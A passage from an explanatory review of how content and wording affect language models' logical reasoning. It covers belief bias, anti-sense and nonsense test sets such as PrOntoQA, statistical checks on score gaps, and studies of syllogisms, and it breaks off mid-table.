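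d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It equals 1 at both thresholds.

Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, in general, believability did not affect people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A language model's accuracy can also fall without any loss of this ability. If every right answer in an anti-sense set is "yes", the model might only have become more reluctant to say yes.

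### Whether a gap is more than noise

In an invented example, a model answers 180 of 200 commonsense questions correctly and 168 of the 200 matching anti-sense questions, a gap of 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger collection, so a different 200 questions might have given a different gap. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Here the standard errors are 2.1 and 2.6 points. If we treat the two sets as unrelated, the interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, so there might be no gap.

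But the sets are not unrelated, since each anti-sense question has a commonsense twin. The pairs might come out like this:

| | Anti-sense right | Anti-sense wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense right** | 164 | 16 |
| **Commonsense wrong** | 4 | 16 |

Miller recommends taking the difference within each pair and calculating the standard error of those differences. He describes the method for two models answering the same questions, but it works just as well for one model answering two versions of each question. The interval now runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty.

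Jiang and colleagues use the McNemar test, which counts only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. There are 20 of these in the table. If the words made no difference, about half should go each way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1% of the time. They applied the test to a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest three of twenty-five horses. When they changed the horses to other animals, such as bunnies, GPT-4 and Claude solved only the original more often than they solved only the altered version.

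Some studies of people, such as *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, count a response as biased only if the person gets the conflicting item wrong and its matched counterpart right. That count would be 16 here. It probably overstates the bias, because the four pairs with the opposite result suggest that some of the 16 were ordinary slips.

Even a large gap in scores is hard to interpret if the questions aren't matched. Tighidet and colleagues object that an earlier benchmark, CofCa, used different questions for its factual and fictitious texts, so its reported gap could be entirely due to the questions. Their own test has twelve questions on each document and ten fictitious variants of each question. Answers about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole documents. On DROP, a reading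 test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results.

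A gap near zero is also uncertain. If the 20 changed pairs had split ten and ten, the measured gap would be zero, but the interval would still run from about −4.4 to 4.4 points. To show that names make little difference, a researcher has to set a limit on what counts as little and check that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. With the same proportion of changed pairs, narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 960 pairs in total.

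### Weak models and easy questions

A model that guesses on everything scores about 50% on all three sets and has no accuracy gap. Now suppose that a share b of a model's answers follow belief, a share g are guesses whatever the content, and the rest, r, come from inference. Then:

- commonsense accuracy = r + b + g/2
- anti-sense accuracy = r + g/2
- accuracy gap = b

The gap measures only how often the model follows belief. A weak model with r = 0.1, b = 0.05 and g = 0.85 scores 57.5% and 52.5%, a gap of 5 points. A much better reasoner with r = 0.8 and b = 0.2 scores 100% and 80%, a gap of 20 points. Ranking the two by gap would put the model that mostly guesses first. A small gap is therefore informative only if accuracy is well above chance, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for questions with four equally likely options.

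Psychologists call it a floor effect when a task is so hard that everyone scores near the minimum and real differences don't show in their scores. A ceiling effect is the same problem with a task that is too easy. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery* gives an example of each, from tests of emotion and learning in healthy adults. In one learning task, 32 of 100 participants did so poorly that the researchers couldn't calculate the task's main measure for them.

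The ceiling matters more for current models, many of which solve short deductions easily. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, people and models both scored highly on the simplest task, and content made relatively little difference. On syllogisms, where accuracy was lower, both did significantly better when the content supported the logic. A designer who finds no gap at 99% accuracy can add steps or distractors until the model makes mistakes, then compare the versions again.

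### Why equal scores are not enough

Purely formal inference uses only the structure of a question, so it must give the same answer when the names change and the structure doesn't. If a model's answers change systematically when only the names change, something other than form is affecting them, though it may be affecting how the model reads the sentences rather than how it reasons from them.

Insensitivity to names doesn't show that a system reasons correctly. A program that always answers "yes" is completely insensitive to names. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver pipeline was almost as insensitive, and it rejected about half of the valid arguments whatever they were about.

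High accuracy on every set doesn't show that a model is reasoning either. If a test's valid arguments all had three premises and its invalid ones had four, a model could score 100% on the commonsense, anti-sense and nonsense sets just by counting premises, because changing the words doesn't change the number of premises. The same is true of any shortcut based on sentence order, length or the position of words like "some" and "not". CLadder's causal questions also permit shortcuts.

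A system can be formal and correct but still very limited. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) convert each syllogism into a standard pattern and look it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Their system got a perfect combined score, but the table has no entry for arguments outside those patterns, such as the one about the dog chasing the cat.

Researchers can look for broader ability by setting different tasks on the same logic. Besides asking models to judge validity, Rabern and colleagues asked them to translate sentences into logical formulas and to construct countermodels, which are situations where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In their abstract, on the website of the research centre MCML, they report that conventional models judged validity well but did much worse on the other two tasks, while recent reasoning models did well on all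 three.

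## Deduction with family relations and invented categories

In 2022 and 2023, changing the words in a short deduction could lower a leading language model's accuracy by twenty points or more. Researchers found this mainly in deductions about family relationships and hierarchies of categories. Reasoning models, which write a long series of steps before answering, now solve such problems almost perfectly. The older results are still useful for working out what caused the drops.

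### Family trees with renamed relations

Tang and colleagues used ten artificial families from a dataset called Symbolic Tree. Each family has 26 members, described by about 35 basic facts about their sex and parentage. Rules define 28 further relations, from "father" to the daughter of someone's cousin. Each family has 300 true statements that follow from the facts and rules, and 300 false ones made by replacing a person in a true statement with a random one. A model has to tell the true statements from the false ones, so guessing scores about 50%.

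They also set the reverse problem, called induction. The model saw a rule with blanks in it and many facts about a relation, and had to fill in the blanks. An answer counted only if it matched the correct rule exactly. There were 28 rules, so each was worth 3.6 points.

The table gives scores in per cent. The symbol version replaces the names of the relations with r1, r2 and so on, and the shuffled (anti-sense) version swaps the names among the relations.

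| Version | Deduction, ChatGPT | Deduction, GPT-4 | Induction, ChatGPT | Induction, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 71.8 | 90.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary words, without the rules (deduction) or facts (induction) | 70.1 | 90.4 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
| Symbols | 53.7 | 67.6 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Shuffled words | 48.9 | 73.4 | 7.1 | 17.8 |

GPT-4 found ten of the 28 rules when the relations had ordinary names but it had no facts. It found only six when it had all the facts but symbols replaced the names. Without facts, it can only have relied on what words like "aunt" mean.

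Tang and colleagues concluded that the models reason with the meanings of words rather than with symbols, and that they do even worse on shuffled words than on symbols. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. GPT-4's deduction score was 5.8 points higher with shuffled words than with symbols. ChatGPT's was lower (48.9% against 53.7%), but these scores match those for a single family, and with 600 statements neither is clearly different from guessing. In induction, ChatGPT found two rules in both versions, and GPT-4 found five with shuffled words and six with symbols.

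If GPT-4 also judged the 600 statements about one family, its 5.8-point lead has a margin of error of about 5 points, so some of it may be luck. But the shuffled version also shouldn't necessarily produce a lower score. A model that ignores the shuffled rules and relies on the ordinary meanings will reject true statements, such as one that calls a brother a sister. It will probably also reject most of the false statements, correctly, so its score will be around 50%, the same as for guessing.

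Irrelevant facts, as well as the lack of meaning, made induction harder in the symbol version. In another experiment, people removed the facts irrelevant to each question before ChatGPT saw it. Its induction score rose from 7.1% to 67.9%, or from two rules to 19. The starting scores match those for symbols, so ChatGPT could often find a rule about r14 once people had picked out the relevant facts. Removing the irrelevant facts made little difference in deduction, where ChatGPT's score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 56.1% to 59.5%.

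Tang and colleagues also reported that replacing people's names had little effect, which was true once symbols had replaced the relations. When the relations kept their ordinary names, however, replacing names such as Alice with e1, e2 and so on lowered ChatGPT's score from 69.3% to 63.6%, or from 66.1% to 58.9% with step-by-step reasoning. This may be because a first name usually indicates a person's sex, so the model doesn't have to look it up.

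The deduction prompts in the table were "few-shot", meaning they included worked examples, which a language model had written. The choice of examples affected scores. On one family written in symbols, ChatGPT scored 55.6% with unchecked examples, 53.6% with a set filtered for mistakes and 40.7% with examples written by hand. Even the filtered set contains errors. One example correctly concludes that Alina is Luisa's granddaughter, but it does so by treating David as Alina's parent, although he is her child according to the given facts. Prompts like these could easily cause a difference of a few points between versions.

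The gap disappeared on ProofWriter, the older collection from which Tang and colleagues took their neutral sentences about squirrels and dogs, where knowledge of the world doesn't help. With no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), ChatGPT scored 69.0% on the easiest problems in ordinary words and 69.1% when symbols replaced the animals and their properties. On the hardest problems, it scored 51.4% and 52.8%. When it reasoned step by step, it did worse with ordinary words, scoring 30.9% on the hardest problems against 38.6% with symbols. These last two scores are below chance because ChatGPT often answered that the matter could not be determined, which was never correct in this version of the test. Familiar words helped in the family problems because the rules there agreed with what ChatGPT had learned in training.

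### True, false and invented categories

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA to separate these possibilities. The questions come in three versions, which they call true, false and fictional. In a true question, the categories are real and so are the links between them:

- Fae is a cat.
- Every cat is a carnivore.
- No carnivore is herbivorous.
- Therefore Fae is not herbivorous.

A false question uses real categories but links them at random, which can produce a premise such as "All mammals are cats". A fictional question uses invented categories such as wumpuses. The proofs take one, three or five steps. Saparov and He tested each combination of settings on 400 questions, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

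Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, and only the largest InstructGPT model, a version tuned to follow instructions, did better than chance. That model did much better on true questions than on the others, and slightly worse on false questions than on fictional ones. Going from three steps to five did not lower its accuracy on true questions. They think the model used its knowledge to skip steps, for instance by going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal".

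Because the questions come from simple templates, a program can check each step of a written proof as well as the final answer. In the five-step fictional questions, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps followed strictly from what came before. Its first mistake was usually a valid step that did not lead toward the answer. From "Fae is a carnivore", one rule leads to "Fae is not herbivorous" and another leads to "Fae is a mammal". Both conclusions are correct, but only the first answers the question. After a misleading step, the model often never returned to the correct proof. It took far fewer misleading steps on true questions. So in this experiment, world knowledge mostly helped the model choose which inference to make next. The model could usually make a single inference about wumpuses without that knowledge.

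Part of the advantage of true questions may also come from the prompts. Saparov and He wrote only three true hierarchies by hand, and drew both the worked examples and the test question from them at random. If each hierarchy was equally likely, about 96% of prompts contained at least one worked example from the same hierarchy as the question. The model could therefore have copied links from the examples. It could not do so for false or fictional questions, because the program made a new random hierarchy for each.

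*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, describes a successor to this dataset, PrOntoQA-OOD, which uses invented categories throughout. "OOD" stands for "out-of-demonstration", because the test proofs differ from the worked examples in length, breadth or the rules of deduction they use, not in what the words mean. The four models tested could often combine rules they had seen separately, but they needed explicit examples of proof by cases and proof by contradiction, both of which involve supposing something temporarily to see what follows.

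### Anti-sense and nonsense versions of PrOntoQA

Gui and Ji made their own altered sets from PrOntoQA by swapping its terms (anti-sense) or replacing them with random strings (nonsense). The table shows the accuracy of three OpenAI models, in per cent. "Steps" means the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

| Model and prompt | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
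|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.25 | 54.50 | 44.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.50 | 61.25 | 78.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, steps | 87.00 | 74.00 | 80.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, steps and worked examples | 85.75 | 70.05 | 74.05 |
| GPT-4o | 85.00 | 67.00 | 78.25 |
| GPT-4o, steps | 86.50 | 80.25 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o, steps and worked examples | 86.50 | 73.50 | 80.00 |

GPT-4o fell from 85% to 67% on the anti-sense set, which more than doubled its errors. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, as they would be if each set had 400 questions. With that many questions, the 95% confidence interval for this 18-point gap runs from about 12 to 24 points. GPT-3.5 has almost no gap only because it was close to guessing on every set.

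If a model infers some answers, guesses some and bases the rest on belief, its nonsense score should fall halfway between its scores on the other two sets. For GPT-4o, the halfway point is 76%, and it scored 78.25%. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o relied on belief for about 18% of the questions. The true share would be higher if belief sometimes led to the right answer in the anti-sense set, which may well happen after random swaps.

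Having GPT-4o write out its steps reduced the gap to 6.25 points, almost entirely by raising the anti-sense score. The commonsense score rose by only 1.5 points. Adding worked examples widened the gap again, to 13 points. Gui and Ji suggest that the examples introduced spurious associations.

### How associations might affect the answer

Gui and Ji explain these results with the causal diagram introduced earlier, E → X ← S → Y, in which only the logical structure S determines the answer Y. They expand the probability of an answer given a prompt as a sum over all possible structures s and events e:

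P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s)

The first factor is the desired reasoning from a structure to its answer. The second is the chance that the prompt has that structure. Gui and Ji attribute the bias to the third factor, because events and structures are correlated in training text.

But the third factor cannot affect the result. For any one structure, the probabilities of all the possible events add up to 1, so the factor disappears from the sum:

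P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) P(s | X)

If events do harm, they must do it elsewhere, possibly in the model's own estimate of P(s | X). A model has to work out the structure from the words, and it might read "cancer causes smoking" as the more familiar "smoking causes cancer". It could then reason correctly from that structure and still give the wrong answer.

Gui and Ji also describe a more direct route, adding an unobserved factor U to the diagram to stand for pre-training associations between events and answers. If these associations affect the model, the mere mention of cats or cancer can draw it towards an answer. Replacing the events with meaningless letters should block both routes, so their method makes sense even though the formula does not show where the problem lies.

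### Replacing events with random letters

Gui and Ji's method, causality-aware post-training, has three stages. First, GPT-4o-mini reads a question and its worked solution, picks out the events or entities, and replaces each with a numbered placeholder. Its prompt includes two or three examples, which a language model drafted and people corrected. A program checks the result and repeats the stage until the replacement is consistent. Second, the program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder. Third, they fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rewritten questions.

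Here is a simplified version of one of their questions, with letters chosen for illustration.

| | Question |
|---|---|
| Before | All tabbies are cats. All cats are felines. All felines are carnivores. All carnivores are mammals. All mammals are furry. No snake is furry. Wren is a tabby. Is Wren furry? |
| After | All Hs are Ts. All Ts are Bs. All Bs are Qs. All Qs are Ms. All Ms are X. No F is X. K is an H. Is K X? |

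The same rewriting takes place at test time, so Qwen never sees the original words of a commonsense, anti-sense or nonsense question. For comparison, Gui and Ji fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on the original wording and tested it on the original wording too. They trained some copies to give only the answer and others to write the steps first. The smallest training set had 100 questions and the largest had 90% of the data. These are the results on PrOntoQA:

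| Wording | Training data | Output | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 questions | answer only | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
| Original | 100 questions | steps and answer | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 |
| Letters | 100 questions | answer only | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| Letters | 100 questions | steps and answer | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 |
| Original | 90% of data | answer only | 100.00 | 58.00 | 77.25 |
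| Original | 90% of data | steps and answer | 100.00 | 74.00 | 83.75 |
| Letters | 90% of data | answer only | 99.25 | 91.50 | 95.50 |
| Letters | 90% of data | steps and answer | 99.50 | 93.00 | 96.75 |

With 100 examples that had questions and answers but no written steps, the letters cut the accuracy gap on the anti-sense set from 38.25 points to 5.25. A model with three billion weights also beat GPT-4o's best anti-sense score of 80.25%. On the causal questions from CLadder, 100 rewritten examples with written steps raised Qwen's anti-sense accuracy from 68.85% to 77.98%.

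Fine-tuning on the original wording produced almost perfect scores on the commonsense set but barely improved scores on the other sets. Training on more questions did not help. The answer-only model scored 61.5% on the anti-sense set after training on 100 questions and 58% after training on nearly all the data. Memorisation would explain this. The three PrOntoQA questions that Gui and Ji print are about prime numbers, tabby cats and butterflies, which suggests that the commonsense set comes from the three hierarchies that Saparov and He wrote by hand. A model trained repeatedly on the same few hierarchies can learn that tabbies are furry and answer without using the premises.

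The letters also lowered commonsense accuracy. Gui and Ji put the drop at no more than 3%, but their table shows larger ones. With 100 training questions, accuracy fell by 10.75 points for the answer-only model and 12 points for the one that wrote steps. With 200, it fell by 7.25 and 5 points. The drop was under a point only with nearly all the data. These drops matter little, though, if the commonsense scores in the original wording came from memory.

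Gui and Ji report one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see whether it matters. They assigned letters in alphabetical order instead of at random, and the model learned faster at first but ended up significantly worse. Their printed tabby example suggests why. Its placeholders are numbered in the order of the proof, so alphabetical letters would turn Wren into A, tabby into B, cat into C, and so on up to G for furry. A model trained on such questions could learn to recite the alphabet instead of following the premises, a shortcut that random letters remove.

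### Inference or skill at renaming

Perfect renaming would turn the questions in all three sets into strings of random letters, leaving Qwen no way to distinguish false premises from true ones. Yet with nearly all the data, the answer-only model scored 99.25% on the commonsense set and 91.5% on the anti-sense set. The meanings of the words cannot have caused this gap, because Qwen's input did not contain the original words. Either GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes when it rewrote the anti-sense questions, or the sets differ in something besides their words, such as the shape of the hierarchies.

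Renaming can introduce mistakes, and there is one even in the examples that people had corrected. The original question is whether 127 is "not real", and the premises mention both the category "real number" and the property "real". Each has its own placeholder, but the rewritten question uses the placeholder for "real number" instead of the one for "real". The answer is still the same because 127 is both. In an anti-sense question, where real numbers might not be real, the same mistake could reverse the answer.

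The comparison is therefore between GPT-4o alone and two models working together. GPT-4o read the original words, while Qwen read questions in which GPT-4o-mini had already replaced them with letters, in both training and testing. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the lettered questions too. It would also help to test Qwen on lettered questions without fine-tuning, and to test the fine-tuned model on anti-sense questions in their original words. If it did well on those, training on letters would have taught it to disregard meaning. Gui and Ji report none of these results, so their experiments show that the two models together are less sensitive to content, but not whether Qwen itself has become less sensitive.

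Even after renaming, the questions may let Qwen get from "K is an H" to "K is X" by a shortcut instead of by inference. In the tabby example, two sentences mention being furry, one about mammals and one about snakes, but only mammals appear in other premises. A model could find the sentence whose category appears elsewhere and take the answer from it, without following the chain from tabby to mammal. All three printed PrOntoQA questions can be solved this way. With 100 training questions, the model that gave only an answer scored 88.75% on the nonsense set, compared with 81% for the one that wrote out its steps. That fits a shortcut better than it fits a five-step inference, although it doesn't prove that Qwen used one. A test with distractors that connect to other premises would show whether it did.

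Renaming still takes skill, because a model must recognise that "cat" and "cats" are one category, that "every" and "not" have to stay, and that "real" and "real number" are different things. A simple program could do most of this in PrOntoQA's rigid sentences, but it is much harder in ordinary prose. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method depends on finding the boundaries of events correctly and may discard useful context.

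In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) divided the work more explicitly. They used language models with fewer than 15 billion weights to translate PrOntoQA questions into a standard logical format, and the solver Z3 to do all the inference. This system achieved almost perfect accuracy with about a fifth of the computation used by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model working alone. Because the small models only translated the questions, the system's accuracy is not evidence that they can reason.

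### Short deductions since 2025

McGinness and Baumgartner also gave PrOntoQA to nine leading models, three each from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. They generated 300 new questions with false categories and distractors, which they considered the hardest kind. Each question took one to three steps. With 300 questions, they counted scores from about 41% to 59% as compatible with guessing. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the 2025 group, were almost perfect. McGinness and Baumgartner had no commonsense set for comparison, but a model that is almost perfect on false premises could score only slightly higher on commonsense ones.

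The improvement came in two stages. Given a question without further instructions, the 2023 models usually wrote just "True" or "False". Two of the three 2024 models wrote out their reasoning unprompted, and McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of that year's progress to this. The 2025 reasoning models wrote even more, often over a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) for a question of three steps or fewer. This agrees with Gui and Ji's finding that written steps help most when the words are misleading.

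*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler task. The model reads a commentary on a penalty shoot-out in which two teams take five shots each, then says who won. Under the ordinary rules, each hit scores a point and the higher score wins. In the altered games, a team may earn ice cream instead of points, the lower score may win, only misses may count, or the players may shoot the net at the ball. Unlike a plain change of names, some of these alterations change who wins, but the model still only has to count and compare.

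They tested 14 models with 100 questions under each set of rules. They sorted the non-reasoning models by price. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of the rules.

| Rules | Five cheap models | Seven expensive models | Two reasoning models | Two reasoning models, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Ice cream instead of points | 98.8 | 95.0 | 100 | 95.0 |
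| Lower score wins | 99.2 | 91.0 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Misses score | 95.6 | 84.6 | 100 | 91.0 |
| Misses score, net shot at ball | 96.4 | 83.1 | 100 | 92.0 |

The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, made no mistakes without worked examples. The other models did well with ice cream and less well when misses scored. Google's Gemma 2 27B was the worst affected, falling from 81% under the ordinary rules to 48%. A model that still counted hits would be right only when the teams tied, which happens in about a quarter of such games, so Gemma cannot have been doing that every time.

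Albright and colleagues point out that these errors could be due to chance rather than to a preference for real football. In a separate analysis, they found that models tended to be less certain when they answered wrongly.

Nearly every model did worse when given worked examples. Harder questions may be part of the reason, because for these prompts Albright and colleagues used only the half of the questions that models had most often got wrong. But the reasoning models also developed a gap they had not had before, getting 99% right under the ordinary rules and 91% when misses scored. With 200 answers behind each figure, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's gap on PrOntoQA also widened when Gui and Ji added examples. A model that solves an odd problem perfectly under one kind of prompt can evidently still get it wrong under another.

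These problems are all short. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) notes that PrOntoQA's published questions stop at four or five steps and that its generator, which has just 17 category names, can't make longer ones. The paper's experiments use new questions of up to 64 steps.

Family-relation problems get harder as they get larger, even when they use ordinary words. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reached F1 scores of up to 0.9 for relations such as "aunt" and "grandson" on the two smaller problem sizes, but just over 0.3 for paternal great-aunts. On the largest size, R1 and two conventional models all scored zero for aunts, grandsons and paternal great-aunts. A drop this sudden may have a cause other than the difficulty of the logic, such as answers that broke off early.

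Wording may matter in family problems too. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tests models on artificial families and concludes in its subtitle that the models' reasoning about kinship "is not indifferent to presentation".

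## Syllogisms with believable, unbelievable and meaningless conclusions

The altered versions of PrOntoQA have false or meaningless premises. Psychologists who study syllogisms more often vary whether the conclusion is believable, so that it can be believable without following from the premises, or follow from them and be unbelievable. Researchers have given language models the same kind of test since 2022. The best models now make almost no mistakes, but some published figures for how much believability affects weaker models' answers are misleading.

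### Belief against logic

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk. The premises place all whales among the mammals and all mammals among the things that walk, so if the premises are true, whales must walk.

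In their example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. All three statements are true, but the premises would still be true if roses were a kind of mushroom. The fault is obvious when the same form is filled with different words: all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects.

People often accept arguments like the one about roses, which is the belief bias described earlier. Their accuracy also depends heavily on a syllogism's logical form. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) cites a review of six studies in which people got 90% right on one form of syllogism and 1% on another. An experiment that happened to put believable conclusions in the easier forms would therefore appear to show a content effect even if content had no influence.

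### People and five models on three tasks

Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models on three tasks in a 2024 *PNAS Nexus* paper. The revised preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, describes the design in detail. They tested Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They also recruited 985 native English speakers in the UK online, in two rounds, and gave each person one question from each task.

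Neither the people nor any of the models showed a statistically significant content effect in accuracy on the easiest task, the one about puddles and seas.

For the second task, the researchers wrote twelve sets of four syllogisms. The syllogisms in each set used the same three nouns, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. The researchers made the nonsense versions by replacing the nouns. People and all five models showed the content effect, which was mostly a tendency to accept believable conclusions. For people and most models, validity affected the answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable.

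On the nonsense syllogisms, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid", but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla leaned strongly that way, whether or not the syllogism was valid. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a model that always answers "valid" from one that guesses, because both get about half of a balanced set right.

The third task was the Wason selection task. In its original form, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show people's drinks and ages.

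Lampinen and colleagues wrote twelve realistic rules, such as one about passengers and passports, and twelve arbitrary ones, such as "if the cards have a plural word, then they have a positive emotion". Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People did no better than chance overall, even after the researchers offered a second group a bonus for a correct answer. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although this difference fell just short of significance for two of the five models.

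Some models did better on nonsense rules than on arbitrary ones, possibly because the two versions don't match exactly. To apply the arbitrary rule, a model has to identify "shoes" as plural. The nonsense rules have the form "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", and the cards repeat phrases like "more bem". In a separate check, however, the models did about equally well on these small inferences in every version.

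The models' accuracy also depended on how the researchers determined each model's answer. They did not let the models write freely. For syllogisms and card problems, they calculated how much the question raised the probability of each possible answer. When they instead took the more probable answer, several models called every syllogism valid, but the others still showed content effects.

### What a human-like error can show

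*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* challenges the assumption that reasoning must be a purely formal operation on symbols. This assumption lay behind some critics' argument that language models may not really reason because they rely on simple heuristics and do better with familiar material. People's answers also depend on content, and we don't usually conclude that people can't reason. So a gap in performance between believable and unbelievable versions of a syllogism doesn't by itself prove that a model isn't reasoning.

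This is a good objection to that inference, but it doesn't show that the models reason. A model might make human errors because it learned from text that contains them. Or it might have learned, as people perhaps do, that believable conclusions are usually true in ordinary situations. The preprint proposes changing models' training data to see which features of their training produce the effect.

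To see whether logic has an effect apart from belief, we can compare valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions are equally believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the people in the experiment by Evans and colleagues accepted far more of the valid arguments than of the invalid ones, so they must have responded to the logic despite their large belief bias. In the same comparison, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models accepted most valid arguments but also too many invalid ones, while Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged arguments mostly by their content. The objection is therefore a better defence of the first group than of the second.

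The syllogisms that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, even among items of the same type, and the models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

More recent models resemble people less closely. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports scores on the English version of a modified selection task of 100% for Gemini, 98.3% for Claude, 84.9% for ChatGPT and 19.0% for people. In Russian, ChatGPT scored 45.3%, while Gemini and Claude both scored 100%. Translation should leave the logic unchanged, so ChatGPT's result depended on the wording, even though the rule was no less believable in Russian.

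### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense terms, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They gave all 160 to 14 models, using four kinds of prompt and three settings for randomness.

Six models scored above 95% and five scored below 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 99.6%. Worked examples again did not help. Average accuracy was 82.7% without them and 79.1% with four.

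The study defines bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. Bias averaged 10.8 points. It was below 2 points for each of the four most accurate models and highest, at 46.9 points, for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B.

Most of that 46.9-point bias probably doesn't come from belief. Poddar and colleagues counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, which made the four groups very uneven. Their totals imply 18 valid and believable items, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A program that answered "incorrect" regardless of the question would get 64 of the 82 items right where logic and belief supposedly agree, and 20 of the 78 where they conflict. That would give it a bias of 52 points.

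The last column of this table shows the bias we would expect if each model accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates but believability had no effect. We calculated it from the group sizes and each model's published precision and recall.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Reported bias | Expected without any influence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
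| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2% | 2.0% | 46.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 9.2% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 42.8% | 0.3% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 53.9% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

Llama 3.2 3B rarely accepts any argument, and this accounts for all but 4 points of its bias. Google's Gemma tends to accept arguments. Its reported bias is 11 points higher than we would expect from a model that ignored belief, even though the score is negative, which would normally suggest a preference for unbelievable conclusions. Belief may affect Gemma the most of the four models. The average of 10.8 points is therefore a poor estimate of belief bias. The tiny figures for the best models are more trustworthy, because a model that is right about 99% of the time can't have much bias of any kind.

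Nonsense items are more useful when each is compared with its original. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to both versions in 99.2% of pairs. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.2 3B each did so in 92.1%, but DeepSeek's overall accuracy was 95.8% and Llama's was 59.2%. Llama was consistent mainly because it kept answering "incorrect".

Poddar and colleagues also checked how often the answers matched the believability of the conclusions. The average was 56.2%, and they conclude that models struggle to judge plausibility. But they had asked the models only whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Perfect answers to that question would match believability on 82 of the 160 items, or 51%.

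### A competition and a table of 24 forms

The SemEval competition on syllogisms had four subtasks. In the first, systems judged whether English syllogisms were valid. The second added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the relevant ones. The third and fourth repeated these tasks in twelve languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training. One has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. Its conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from those premises.

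At least nine of the 35 entries in the first subtask got a perfect score. Some of the others, from the leaderboards that Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) reprint in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* and from the paper by Kartáč and colleagues, were as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
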